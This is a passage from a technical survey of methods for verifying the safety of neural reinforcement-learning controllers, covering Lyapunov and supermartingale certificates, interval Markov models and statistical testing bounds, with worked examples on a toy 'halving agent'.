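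Suppose the learner must find the number c in V(x) = ReLU(x) + c ReLU(−x) for the lopsided agent. It first tries c = 1. The verifier returns x = 1, from which V rises from 1 to 1.5, so c must be below 2/3. The learner next tries c = 0.4, and the verifier returns x = −1, from which V rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so c must be above 0.5. The learner then tries c = 0.6, and the verifier finds no violation.

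Low training loss doesn't prove a policy safe or stable, because it covers only the states in the training set. The earlier policy halves x except when x lies between 0.01 and 0.02, where it jumps by +2. If the learner tests V = x² at 100 random states between 0 and 1, it misses this band about 37% of the time. The loss is then zero, yet the policy fails from every start above the band. Taking more samples does not remove the problem, because a band from 0.0001 to 0.0002 would be just as dangerous, and 10,000 samples would miss it about as often.

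In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) use a fast gradient-based search to find violations during training, though it can miss some. They run the verifier α,β-CROWN only after training, to check the whole region by branch and bound. Earlier methods with formal guarantees used a computationally intensive solver in every round of training.

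Their other change concerns where V has to decrease. Verifiers work best on boxes, so earlier methods checked the inequality throughout a box and then certified the largest set of the form V < ρ that fitted inside it. This wastes effort on states outside the certified set. Yang and colleagues require each state in the box to satisfy one of two conditions:

- V is at least ρ, so the state is outside the certified set.
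- V decreases by the required proportion and the next state is still in the box.

The states in the box with V below ρ then form an invariant, and every trajectory that starts there converges. The next state has to be in the box because the agent might otherwise jump to an unchecked state.

In the paper's two-dimensional example, each step multiplies the state by 0.9, V is the squared distance from the target, and the box is a square. The new condition certifies the whole square, while the older approach certifies only the largest circle inside it, about 79% of the area. The gap grows quickly with dimension. In six dimensions, the largest ball inside the cube fills only about 8% of it.

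| System | Variables | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 h |
| Pendulum, only the angle observed | 4 | 94 s |
| Quadrotor that observes through lidar | 8 | 8.9 h |

In the last two systems, the controller cannot observe the full state, so a second network estimates it. The proof must show that the estimation errors shrink too, so they count as extra variables.

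For the pendulum and the vehicle, the certified region strictly contains those of all the earlier methods compared. On the quadrotors, the gradient search kept finding violations throughout training under the older condition. For the pendulum that observes only its angle, Yang and colleagues limit the motor to a third of the torque that gravity can exert, whereas earlier work on fully observed pendulums allowed about eight times that torque. Any comparison of certified regions should therefore state the motor limits.

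The proofs assume exact equations of motion and allow uncertainty only in the initial conditions, so they don't cover sensor noise. The results show how large a system the verifier can handle, but the controllers learn to satisfy the certificate's inequalities rather than to maximize a reward, so a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning may have no certificate that is as easy to check.

The final check must cover the whole region. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier method's verification code had skipped parts of the region for a six-variable aircraft model. The corrected code failed on that system.

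In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues use this work as their example of neural Lyapunov verification. They also point out that learning a certificate does not remove the need for verification, because the certificate is itself a network that someone has to verify.

The tools are becoming easier to apply. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to supply the dynamics, controller and Lyapunov function V as ordinary PyTorch modules. Its example is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable system. The check requires V to decrease wherever its value lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂, and leaves out the states nearest the target.

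This kind of certificate proves that the system gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it converges to the target. The system may never converge. For example, if the halving agent's actions can be off by up to 0.1, x² is certain to fall only when |x| is above 0.2, and a persistent error can hold the agent at 0.2 forever.

### Combining a hand-written proof with a network check

Engineers have already proved many control rules safe by hand. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that reuses these proofs for neural networks. It starts with a control envelope, a rule that gives the permitted actions in each state and keeps any controller that obeys it safe forever. The envelope is first proved safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving properties of systems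 that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. VerSAILLE then turns the envelope into a specification for the network, which a neural network verifier can check.

A suitable envelope for the halving agent requires the action to satisfy −2 < x + a < 2 whenever |x| < 2. One can easily prove by hand that any controller that obeys this rule stays safe, so the verifier only has to show that the network obeys it for every x between −2 and 2. The halving agent does, but the agent with a = −2.5x breaks the rule at x = 1.5, where its next state would be −2.25.

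The network check is step-wise, so it needs no copies of the network for later steps. The hand-written proof covers the environment and unlimited time. Together they prove much more than an ordinary step-wise check, because the rule comes from a proof about the closed loop.

Realistic envelopes are often nonlinear. A car at speed v that can brake at rate r travels v²/(2r) before stopping, so a rule that always leaves room to stop involves v². Many network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built Mosaic, which is sound and complete for polynomial conditions on piecewise linear networks such as ReLU networks.

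They applied the method to networks for vertical aircraft collision avoidance, a problem that the tools in the ARCH-COMP competition checked for only ten decisions. In some scenarios they proved safety for unlimited time. In others, which were unsafe, they listed all the regions that contain counterexamples.

### What a failed proof means

A policy may be safe even when one of these proofs fails. With k-induction, the failed step may start from a state that the agent never visits, like the move from 1.3 to 0.65. Raising k does not always fix this. If the model contains an unreachable loop of good states with an exit to a bad one, a path can go round the loop any number of times before leaving, so the second query has a solution for every k. The proof then needs an added invariant that excludes the loop.

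A search for a certificate can also fail because none of the functions it covers is a valid certificate. The lopsided agent is both safe and stable, but a search limited to multiples of x² would never find a certificate for it.

Other proofs succeed but cover too few starting states to be useful. If the halving agent is checked with V = x² only in the box from −0.5 to 0.5, the certificate does not cover a start at 1, even though that start is safe. Anyone relying on a certificate should first check that the certified region contains every state from which the agent may start.

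Timeouts are even weaker evidence that a property is false. For example, whiRL 1.0 timed out when checking whether Aurora eventually responds to heavy packet loss, but Amir and colleagues later reported a proof that it does.

With VerSAILLE, a network can violate the envelope and still be safe, because the envelope can be stricter than necessary. For example, any controller that follows the rule that each step must reduce |x| by at least 60% is safe, but the halving agent is also safe and violates this rule at every state except 0.

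Showing that a policy is unsafe requires a trajectory from a permitted initial state to an unsafe state, in a model that matches the real system. Bounded model checking and simulation can search for such a trajectory, so it makes sense to run one of them alongside any proof attempt. If the proof attempt returns a counterexample, the next step is to check whether the agent can reach the counterexample's starting state.

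## Bounding the probability of failure from a model

The faulty halving agent, whose state doubles instead of halving with probability 0.1 at each step, cannot be proved safe in the worst case. But if the model gives the probability of each fault or disturbance, we can prove an upper bound on the probability of failure without any test runs. Some methods reduce the closed loop to a finite model and calculate the probability there, usually for a fixed number of steps. Others look for a function of the state that decreases on average, and the resulting bound can cover unlimited time.

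### Failure within a fixed number of steps

Let Fₖ(x) be the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within k steps of starting at x, and let P(x, x′) be the probability of moving from x to x′ in one step. Then:

- Fₖ(x) = 1 if x is unsafe.
- F₀(x) = 0 if x is safe.
- Otherwise, Fₖ(x) = Σ P(x, x′) Fₖ₋₁(x′), summed over the possible next states x′.

For the faulty agent, the last line becomes Fₖ(x) = 0.9 Fₖ₋₁(x/2) + 0.1 Fₖ₋₁(2x). Starting from 0.1, the agent fails within five steps only if five faults occur in a row, which has probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Within seven steps, it can also fail through six faults and one halving, which raises the probability to 0.00145%. The probability of ever failing is (1/9)⁵, about 0.0017%, so most of the risk comes in the first few steps.

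Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm apply this kind of recursion to models with finitely many states. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such a model in Python, check its properties and extract policies from it. According to *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Storm can check a property by exploring only the parts of the model most relevant to it.

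Most agents in this literature have continuous states and may start anywhere in a range, so there are infinitely many starting states to check. A verifier therefore has to group states before it can use a model checker.

### Grouping states into boxes

Suppose a verifier divides the safe values of |x| into four boxes of width 0.5. A fault in the lowest box, from 0 to 0.5, moves some states to the second box and leaves others in the lowest. The verifier tracks only which box the agent is in, so it has to allow both outcomes and assume the more dangerous one. This gives a finite Markov decision process in which each choice represents a different group of states inside a box, rather than an action by the agent. The highest failure probability over all choices is an upper bound on the true failure probability.

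The bound can be far above the true probability of failure. From 0.1, the real agent needs five more doublings than halvings to fail. The boxes allow failure after only three faults, because the verifier may place the agent near the top of the lowest box every time. The bound for five steps is 0.289%, almost 300 times the true value. For 1,000 steps it is about 62%, and it tends to 100% as the horizon grows, although the true probability never exceeds 0.0017%.

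Boxes that match the dynamics give a much tighter bound. If the edges are at 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, each fault moves one whole box exactly onto the next, and the five-step bound equals the true probability, 0.001%. Real systems rarely allow such an exact match, so verifiers have to search for good boxes.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) automates this search with a tool called MOSAIC. The tool starts with boxes that cover the initial states and uses branch and bound on the network to split each one until the policy chooses the same action throughout every piece. It then uses interval arithmetic to bound where each piece could go under each possible fault, and repeats the process up to the chosen horizon. A model checker calculates the highest failure probability in the resulting finite model, and MOSAIC refines the boxes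 to tighten the bound.

The randomness comes from a fault model, which lists the sequences of actions that may occur when the controller requests an action, and the probability of each sequence. For example, an action may fail to execute, or it may stick and execute twice. Neither fault would endanger the halving agent, because skipping an action leaves x unchanged and repeating one takes x to 0.

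MOSAIC can bound the probability of failure over a region of starting states, or return a set of starting states from which that probability is guaranteed to be below a chosen limit. Bacci and Parker tested it on cart-pole and pendulum controllers. MOSAIC requires a known environment that is deterministic apart from the faults, a policy without memory or randomness, and a finite set of actions. Each step must also have finitely many possible outcomes, which rules out normally distributed wind, for example.

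### Policies that choose at random

Some deployed policies choose their actions at random, for example to be less predictable to an opponent. The action probabilities then vary continuously with the state, so splitting a box does not usually produce pieces in which they are constant. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give each transition a range of probabilities, which produces an interval Markov decision process.

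Suppose a car's policy brakes with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on where the state lies in a box. If the chance of a later crash is at most 1% after braking and at most 20% otherwise, the worst case is a braking probability of 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%. Robust value iteration repeats this calculation backwards from the horizon, choosing the most dangerous probabilities within their ranges at every step. Bacci and Parker prove that the result is an upper bound on the true failure probability.

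The method finds the ranges by using mixed-integer programming to bound the network's score for each action. The policy turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. An action's probability is therefore highest when its own score is at its highest and all the others are at their lowest. For the other actions, the paper's formula uses one minus the lowest score in place of the lowest score itself, which is unsound. With two actions that both score 0, it gives an upper limit of 27% for a probability of 50%. This looks like a misprint, but anyone reimplementing the method would need to correct it.

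The method splits each box until no action's probability varies by more than a set limit within it. In the table, "fine" means a limit of 0.33 and "coarse" means 0.5. The bouncing ball uses 0.1. "Merged" means the tool replaces a new set of states with an earlier one that contains it, which often saves time but can loosen the bound.

| Task | Steps | Settings | Abstract states | Bound on failure | Time |
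|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small start region | 20 | Rectangles, merged | 411 | 0 | 1 min |
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | Rectangles, merged | 7,796 | 63% | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | Octagons, merged | 6,273 | 0 | 33 min |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | Rectangles, coarse, merged | 3,776 | 62% | 29 min |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | Octagons, fine, not merged | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 min |
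| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles, coarse, merged | 14,726 | 5.7% | 71 min |

The two cruise control rows describe the same task, but one bound is 20 times the other, so a high bound may come almost entirely from the abstraction. The bouncing ball is an even clearer example. Octagons help because they can represent how two variables change together. More general shapes, chosen to follow the boundaries between the policy's actions, did worse on cruise control. With fine splitting and merging, they gave a bound of 47%, compared with 7.8% for octagons.

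These problems are small. The networks have two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and the horizons are typically the longest the tool could handle in three hours. Most of that time goes into building the abstraction rather than solving it.

Intervals can also represent incomplete knowledge of the environment. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) and the tool *DARSY* (2026) learn the intervals from data, while *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how to construct them from sampled data or from a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change. When the intervals come from samples, the final bound holds only with some level of confidence.

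### Bounds from expected decrease

A certificate function can cover unlimited time without dividing the problem into steps. Suppose a function V satisfies three conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
3. At every safe state, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x).

The value of V along a trajectory is then a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its present one. If each trajectory from a start state x₀ is stopped when it first reaches an unsafe state, condition 3 still keeps the expected value of V at any later time t at or below V(x₀). V is at least 1 on the trajectories that have failed by time t and, by condition 1, is never negative on the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of failure by time t. That probability is therefore at most V(x₀). This holds for every t, so V(x₀) also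 bounds the probability of ever failing.

This is a case of Ville's inequality. For a non-negative supermartingale X and any λ > 0, it states that

P(X ever reaches λ) ≤ E[X₀]/λ

For the faulty halving agent, natural candidates are powers of |x|, each divided by its value at 2 so that it equals 1 at the edge of the unsafe region. The table shows the factor by which each candidate changes on average in one step, and the resulting bound when the agent starts at 0.1.

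| Function | Average factor per step | Bound on ever failing |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\|/2 | 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 | 5% |
| x²/4 | 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.625 | 0.25% |
| \|x\|³/8 | 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.9125 | 0.0125% |
| x⁴/16 | 0.9 × 1/16 + 0.1 × 16 = 1.656 | None, because it rises on average |

All three bounds are correct, but the first is about 3,000 times the true value of 0.0017%, and even the third is more than seven times the true value. If a regulator allowed a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, none of the bounds would show that the agent complies, even though its true failure probability is well below that limit. An engineer who sees only the 5% bound might reject a safe agent.

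Steeper functions give better bounds until the rare doublings outweigh the halvings. The highest power that works is about 3.17, for which the average factor is exactly 1 and the bound is 0.0075%. The bound is still above the true probability because the trajectory skips over 2, jumping from 1.6 to 3.2, where the function is much larger than 1. If the agent starts at 1, a single fault takes it exactly to 2, and the same function gives the true probability of 1/9.

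### Learned reach-avoid certificates

A bound on failure doesn't show that the agent ever reaches its goal. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, combine the two requirements in a reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that a reach-avoid property holds with probability at least p, they need a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions:

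1. V is at least 0 everywhere.
2. V is at most 1 at every initial state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least a fixed ε > 0 per step.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that V ever reaches 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. The fixed decrease ε prevents the agent from staying forever between that level and the target, since V would otherwise fall below 0. An agent that never moves would fail condition 4.

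Suppose the faulty halving agent starts with |x| at most 0.1 and has to come within 0.01 of the target. The function V = 1000|x|³ is at most 1 at the start and at least 8,000 where the agent is unsafe. V falls by an average of 8.75% per step, which is more than 0.00008 until the agent comes within 0.01 of the target. The agent therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/8,000, or 99.9875%.

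Žikelić and colleagues represent V as a neural network and train it in a learner-verifier loop. The method can learn a policy at the same time, check a fixed one, or fine-tune one that does not yet meet the specification. It assumes a bounded state space and a known distribution of disturbances. The environment and policy must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs. Unlike MOSAIC, the method allows continuous disturbances and actions. It cannot prove success with probability 1 when there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite. The experiments cover three non-linear reinforcement learning tasks.

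Checking a learned certificate is the hardest part. A common approach divides the state space into cells and uses Lipschitz constants to extend a check at one point to the rest of its cell. As with a Hamilton–Jacobi grid, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Steeper certificates also need smaller cells. To prove a success probability of 99.9999%, the certificate V has to rise from 1 to a million between the initial and unsafe states, but its logarithm only has to rise from 0 to about 14. This is one reason to use logarithmic certificates, which *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) checks cell by cell in this way.

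*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies neural reach-avoid certificates to systems that change continuously under random noise. The guaranteed probability is 1 − 1/β, where β corresponds to 1/(1 − p). The method can certify a given controller or train the controller and certificate together. Joint training helps because a failed certificate otherwise gives little guidance on how to improve the controller.

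### Long-run behavior

Some tasks never finish, such as the office robot's task of repeatedly visiting two offices. Such requirements are ω-regular properties, which are properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognize. They include everything expressible in linear temporal logic. Until 2025, supermartingale certificates could prove that a general ω-regular property held with probability 1, but could bound probabilities below 1 only for simpler properties such as reach-avoid.

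Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, remove this restriction by splitting the proof between two certificates. The first bounds the probability that the agent ever leaves a chosen set of states. The second proves that, if the agent stays in the set, it satisfies the property with probability 1. The probability of staying in the set is then a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the property.

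For the faulty halving agent, the set could be the states with |x| below 2. If the agent never leaves this set, it comes within 0.01 of the target infinitely often, with probability 1. If it starts at 0.1, its probability of ever leaving is at most 0.1³/8 = 0.0125%, so it keeps returning to within 0.01 of the target with probability at least 99.9875%.

The argument requires a property that does not depend on any finite beginning of the run. Visiting the target infinitely often qualifies, but visiting it at least once doesn't, since deleting the beginning might delete the only visit. Treating the target as a state that the agent never leaves often solves this problem.

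Abate, Giacobbe and Roy also show how the choice of set affects the bound. In their example, a gambler with $10 wins $1 with probability 0.51 and loses $1 otherwise. The chance of eventual ruin is about 67%. If the set contains every amount below $50, the certificate proves only that this chance is at least 62%, because it doesn't count gamblers who reach $50 and later lose everything. Raising the limit to $100 gives 66%. In general, a suitable set can bring the bound as close to the true probability as desired, and for finite systems it can make the bound exact.

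Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, reach a similar result with a different kind of automaton. Both groups describe their certificate as the first for ω-regular properties that hold with a probability below 1. Both automate the search for certificates by choosing polynomial templates and using a solver to find coefficients that satisfy the conditions. Henzinger and colleagues require the dynamics and controller to be expressible in polynomial inequalities, and test their method on random walks. Their running example has one state variable and no control input. The theory covers much more general systems, but these experiments are not evidence that the search works for a deep policy.

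Under the earlier rules, a property could be true and still have no certificate. In an example from Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), a gambler repeatedly bets $1 on a fair coin and may borrow without limit. The gambler goes into debt with probability 1, but the expected time before this happens is infinite. A non-negative function that falls by at least ε per step would imply a finite expected time, so no such function can prove that debt is certain.

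Abate and Ichtchenko give rules that are complete for ω-regular properties when the number of states is countable, as when each state is a whole number of dollars. A certificate exists for any such property that holds with probability 1, and if the probability is lower, a certificate exists for a bound as close to it as desired. This result does not cover robots with continuous positions and speeds, although part of the theory applies to them. Completeness does not make the certificate easy to find.

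### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already produces a value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that this function can serve as a certificate under a suitable reward.

Suppose the agent must visit a set of states B infinitely often, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in B and 0 otherwise. With discount factor γ, the value function v(x) is at most C = 1/(1 − γ), so W = C − v is never negative. As the agent approaches B, the reward gets closer, so v rises on average and W falls. For more general properties, the agent is also rewarded in states from which it has no further visits to make. This design requires knowing where the policy can remain forever, but a second design uses only the specification.

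The theorem for the first design assumes that the policy satisfies the property with probability 1 and, in the example above, that the expected time to reach B is at most some fixed H. Under these conditions, W falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.0037 for H = 100 and about 0.0000004 for H = 1,000, although W can be as large as 100. If the actual decrease is nearly this small, a tiny error in a learned value function could invalidate the certificate.

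The experiments avoid this difficulty by using a finite grid world with random movement and calculating the value functions by solving equations instead of training a network. The certificates passed the required checks, and PRISM independently confirmed the probabilities. Whether a deep network can learn a value function accurately enough for larger problems remains open. The method also does not cover agents like the faulty halving agent, whose chance of staying safe is high but below 1.

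### Uncertain probabilities and later changes

A certificate depends on the probabilities in its model, and the tighter bound from |x|³ tolerates much less error in them than the bound from x². For the faulty halving agent, x² falls on average as long as the fault probability is at most 0.2, but |x|³ does so only up to 1/9. If the true fault probability is 0.15 instead of 0.1, the chance of ever failing from a start at x = 0.1 is about 0.017%. This exceeds the 0.0125% bound from |x|³, while the 0.25% bound from x² still holds.

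*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) covers a range of possible models in one proof. It treats each unknown parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, then applies an ordinary certificate to the enlarged system. The certificate and the controller may both depend on the parameter, so the controller can act differently when faults are more common. The method can also divide the parameter range into values for which the specification holds, values for which it fails, and values left undecided. The algorithms require polynomial models. The running example has one state variable and two parameters, and the benchmarks are continuous random walks.

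Certification is more limited if the model has no known form. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) addresses reaching a goal with probability 1 and leaves reach-avoid tasks and full temporal logic to future work.

The environment may also change after certification, such as when a spill makes part of a warehouse floor slippery. Repeating the proof for a neural certificate takes a lot of computation. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how to recover a weaker guarantee from the old certificate. This requires knowing where the dynamics may have changed, but not how.

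VeRecycle treats the changed region as if entering it might always lead to failure. If m is the lowest value of the reach-avoid certificate in that region, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever entering it to 1/m. The new guaranteed probability is therefore

min(p, 1 − 1/m)

where p is the old one. Suppose the faulty halving agent starts within 0.1 of the target and the dynamics change wherever |x| is 0.5 or more. The certificate 1000|x|³ is at least 125 there, so the guarantee falls from 99.9875% to 99.2%.

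The paper's main example is a warehouse robot whose two state variables are its coordinates. After a change in a nearby room, VeRecycle lowers the guaranteed probability that the robot completes one leg of its route, from 0.88 to 0.70. Lutz and colleagues report that the method takes three orders of magnitude less computation than full recertification. They prove that no higher guarantee is possible with the same certificate and policy without more information about the change, although a new certificate might give a higher one.

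If m is below 1, the formula fails and nothing can be recovered. For the faulty halving agent, this happens if the change affects any state less than 0.1 from the target. The agent then needs a new proof, even if the change is harmless. Developers can also monitor a certificate while the agent runs, which is the subject of *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026).

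## Estimating failure from simulated or real runs

The bounds in the previous section require a model that gives the probability of each fault or disturbance, and often there is no such model. A telephone network operator, for example, may receive a trained agent as a program that it can run but not inspect. The operator can run the agent many times, count the failures and calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure. Researchers call this statistical model checking. It works for neural networks of any size, but the result applies only to conditions like those in the runs.

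### From a count of failures to a bound

The procedure has five steps:

1. Define a run: the distribution of starting conditions, the random disturbances, the length and what counts as a failure.
2. Fix the policy, so that no training or selection happens after this point.
3. Fix the number of runs, N.
4. Carry out the runs, drawing a new start and new disturbances independently each time, and count the failures, k.
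5. Calculate the bound.

The second step matters because the runs must be new to the policy. For example, *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) fixes the policy first, then draws test episodes independently of training and model selection.

The usual choice for the last step is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures in N runs would have a probability of only δ:

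Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

The confidence level is at least 1 − δ for any number of runs. If none of the N runs fails, the upper bound p on the failure probability satisfies (1 − p)ᴺ = δ, which gives a bound of about 3/N at 95% confidence.

Suppose we run the faulty halving agent 10,000 times from 0.1, with runs long enough to show practically every failure, and it never fails. The 95% upper bound on its failure probability is then about 0.03%. The true probability is 0.0017%, so 10,000 runs would show no failure about 84% of the time. The bound is correct but about 18 times the true value, and more runs lower it only slowly.

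| Limit to be shown with 95% confidence | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails | Chance that the faulty agent has no failure in the second column's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 60% |
| 0.002% | 150,000 | 237,000 | 8% |

The agent satisfies all four limits, but a test of 150,000 runs usually would not show that it satisfies the last one. A test plan that allows for one or two failures must include the extra runs from the start.

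*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to decide whether to accept an agent from an outside supplier. It counts a run as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. If it counted only safety violations, an agent could appear safe by ending every run immediately.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on average reward and requires only that the return lie between known limits a and b. With confidence 1 − δ, the true average is at least the average measured over N runs minus (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). The inequality bounds rare failures poorly. After 10,000 runs without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the failure probability at 95% confidence, while the exact binomial bound is 0.03%.

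GS and colleagues also repeat the test over a grid of noise levels in the agent's sensors and actions to find the conditions in which the agent is reliable enough to deploy. Each bound covers only one noise level, so with 100 levels and 95% confidence in each bound, up to five could be wrong on average. Requiring 99.95% confidence in each bound gives 95% confidence in all 100 at once, but raises the bound for 10,000 runs without a failure from 0.03% to 0.076%.

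### Deep statistical model checking

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) used the name "deep statistical model checking" for statistical model checking of neural network policies. The method requires a Markov decision process that a computer can simulate. At each step, the simulator passes the current state to the network, carries out the action the network returns and draws the next state at random.

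In the test problem, Racetrack, a car on a grid must reach a finish line without hitting a wall. The agent chooses among nine accelerations, but with 20% probability the road is slippery and the choice has no effect. For every cell of the track, the tool estimates the probability that a car starting there at rest will crash. Each estimate is within one percentage point of the true value with 95% confidence.

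The crash probability was mostly below 10% on the smallest of three tracks, but above 50% over significant parts of the map on the other two. The maps also revealed problems that were not visible in the training rewards. On one track, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, but the chance of reaching the finish fell below 25% in an area near the start. On a ring-shaped track, an agent trained only from the starting line found a route along the bottom and never learned to drive the top.

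The number of runs needed for a given error does not depend on the number of states. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 runs are always enough for an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence. In a later experiment with up to almost 150 million states, the number of runs barely rose with the size of the track, although each run took longer. Half-trained agents were the hardest to assess because their results vary most, with some runs ending in a crash and others reaching the finish.

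An estimate accurate to within one percentage point is enough to reveal these weaknesses, but it would not distinguish the faulty halving agent's true failure probability of 0.0017% from one of 0.5%.

### Tests repeated until they pass

A confidence level is valid only for the testing plan used to calculate it. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of runs, and its developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The agent has a 4.9% chance of passing a test of 300 runs without a failure. If the developer repeats the test until the agent passes, the chance of a pass within 20 attempts is 63%. The chance is the same if the developer trains 20 such agents, tests each once and reports only one that passed.

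Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, recommend writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run. They study robots that learn from human demonstrations, but their bounds treat the policy as a black box and so also apply to reinforcement learning. They note that robotics papers commonly use fewer than 50 runs. Even with 50 runs and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%.

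Their bound is tighter than Clopper–Pearson on average because it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. After 50 clean runs, a draw of 0 gives 5.8%, the same as Clopper–Pearson, and a draw of 0.5 gives 4.5%. The tester must draw the number only once, since redrawing it until the bound looks good would be another form of repeated testing.

A developer who expects several attempts can divide the permitted error among them. For 20 attempts with 95% confidence overall, each needs 99.75% confidence, which takes about 600 clean runs instead of 300. Sequential tests are more flexible because the tester can check the results after every run and stop at any time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for comparing two robot policies. In the paper's simulations, STEP kept false positives within the chosen limit, whereas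 repeating a standard fixed-size test as results arrived did not. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to ranking policies.

Repeated attempts can also be part of the training method. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* trains a robot controller, tests it on randomly drawn scenarios and adds any failures to the training set before trying again. If the test finds no failures, the controller passes, and the method repeats the process with a larger region of starting states. The risk that an unsafe controller passes grows with the number of attempts, unless each attempt uses a stricter confidence level.

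The final regions were 6 times as large as mathematically certified ones for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. Part of this gain comes from the weaker guarantee. The method draws starting states uniformly from the region, so a permitted failure probability of 1% could mean that the controller always fails in 1% of the region.

### Many runs in few environments

Extra runs do not always add independent evidence. Suppose a warehouse robot completes 1,000 runs without failure in each of ten randomly chosen warehouses. Those 10,000 runs cover only ten warehouses. Even if the robot is completely safe in all ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of warehouses in which it is unsafe is 26%.

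*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with both sources of uncertainty. It first uses the runs to bound the agent's performance in each sampled task, then uses these bounds to give a guarantee for a task the agent has not seen.

Real runs are expensive, so *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes combining a few of them with many simulated ones. If the simulator is inaccurate, even a million simulated runs can give a precise but wrong estimate of the real failure rate. One remedy is to run some scenarios both in simulation and in reality, and use the differences to correct the simulated average. The confidence interval must then include the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on the number of real runs.

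### Conformal prediction for trajectories

Conformal prediction, which Ma and colleagues use to bound the errors of a learned model, can also bound the behavior of whole trajectories. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the method. The tester gives each of K runs a score, such as the agent's greatest distance from its target, and sorts the scores. The next run's score is then at most the p-th smallest, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

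p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 runs and a probability of 95%, p is 95. In a typical set of 99 runs of the faulty halving agent from 0.1, about 11 reach a distance of 0.2 and only one or two of those reach 0.4. The 95th smallest score is therefore 0.2, far below the unsafe distance of 2.

The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. The next score is then equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive steps of one run generally are not, so each score has to describe a whole run. Runs used to train the policy can't be used either.

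The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the tester might have drawn. For a particular set, the probability that the next run stays within the bound (the coverage) may be higher or lower. If scores vary continuously, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 2.2 percentage points for 99 runs and 0.7 for 999.

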